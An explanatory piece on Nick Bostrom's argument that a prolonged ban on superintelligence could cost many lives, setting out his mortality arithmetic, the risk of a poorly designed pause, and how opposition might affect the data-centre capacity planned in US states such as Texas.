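Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risks of AI to a wide audience, said in a 2023 interview with UnHerd that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He feared that criticism of AI could build on itself until hardly anyone dared to defend the technology, and that a ban passed in that atmosphere might become permanent. He thought this had become more plausible, though he did not predict it.

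In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves greatly. He favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year ban would result in roughly 120 million more deaths, or 1.5% of the world's 8 billion people. If only the lives of people now alive count, the ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent most deaths, the ban would have to lower that chance by more than ten points. Bostrom's worry is therefore strongest for a ban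 that lasts long after researchers have learned how to make AI safe.

Public opposition could lead to limits on AI as it did with geoengineering, where opponents blocked the experiments that might have answered their concerns. A permanent ban on AI would be harder to maintain, because every country with enough computers would have to keep to it. Local restrictions could still do damage without making anyone much safer, for example by raising the price of ordinary AI services while the most dangerous training moves to another state or to the Gulf.

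So far, opposition has changed little for the most capable AI systems. The New York and California safety laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not limit how capable their systems can be. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction worldwide, and the companies that build the leading models usually get first use of new capacity.

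Opponents have a better chance of affecting the capacity added in 2028. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, and developers had not started building most of it by November 2026. Texas accounts for almost 30% of the total. About 30 gigawatts, nearly half the total, is expected in states where at least one nominee for governor wanted a pause, though some of those nominees lost and many projects may already have their permits. If Hinojosa keeps her promise and the Texas legislature takes until the end of May to agree on new rules, the state will have gone several months without issuing permits when developers most need them.
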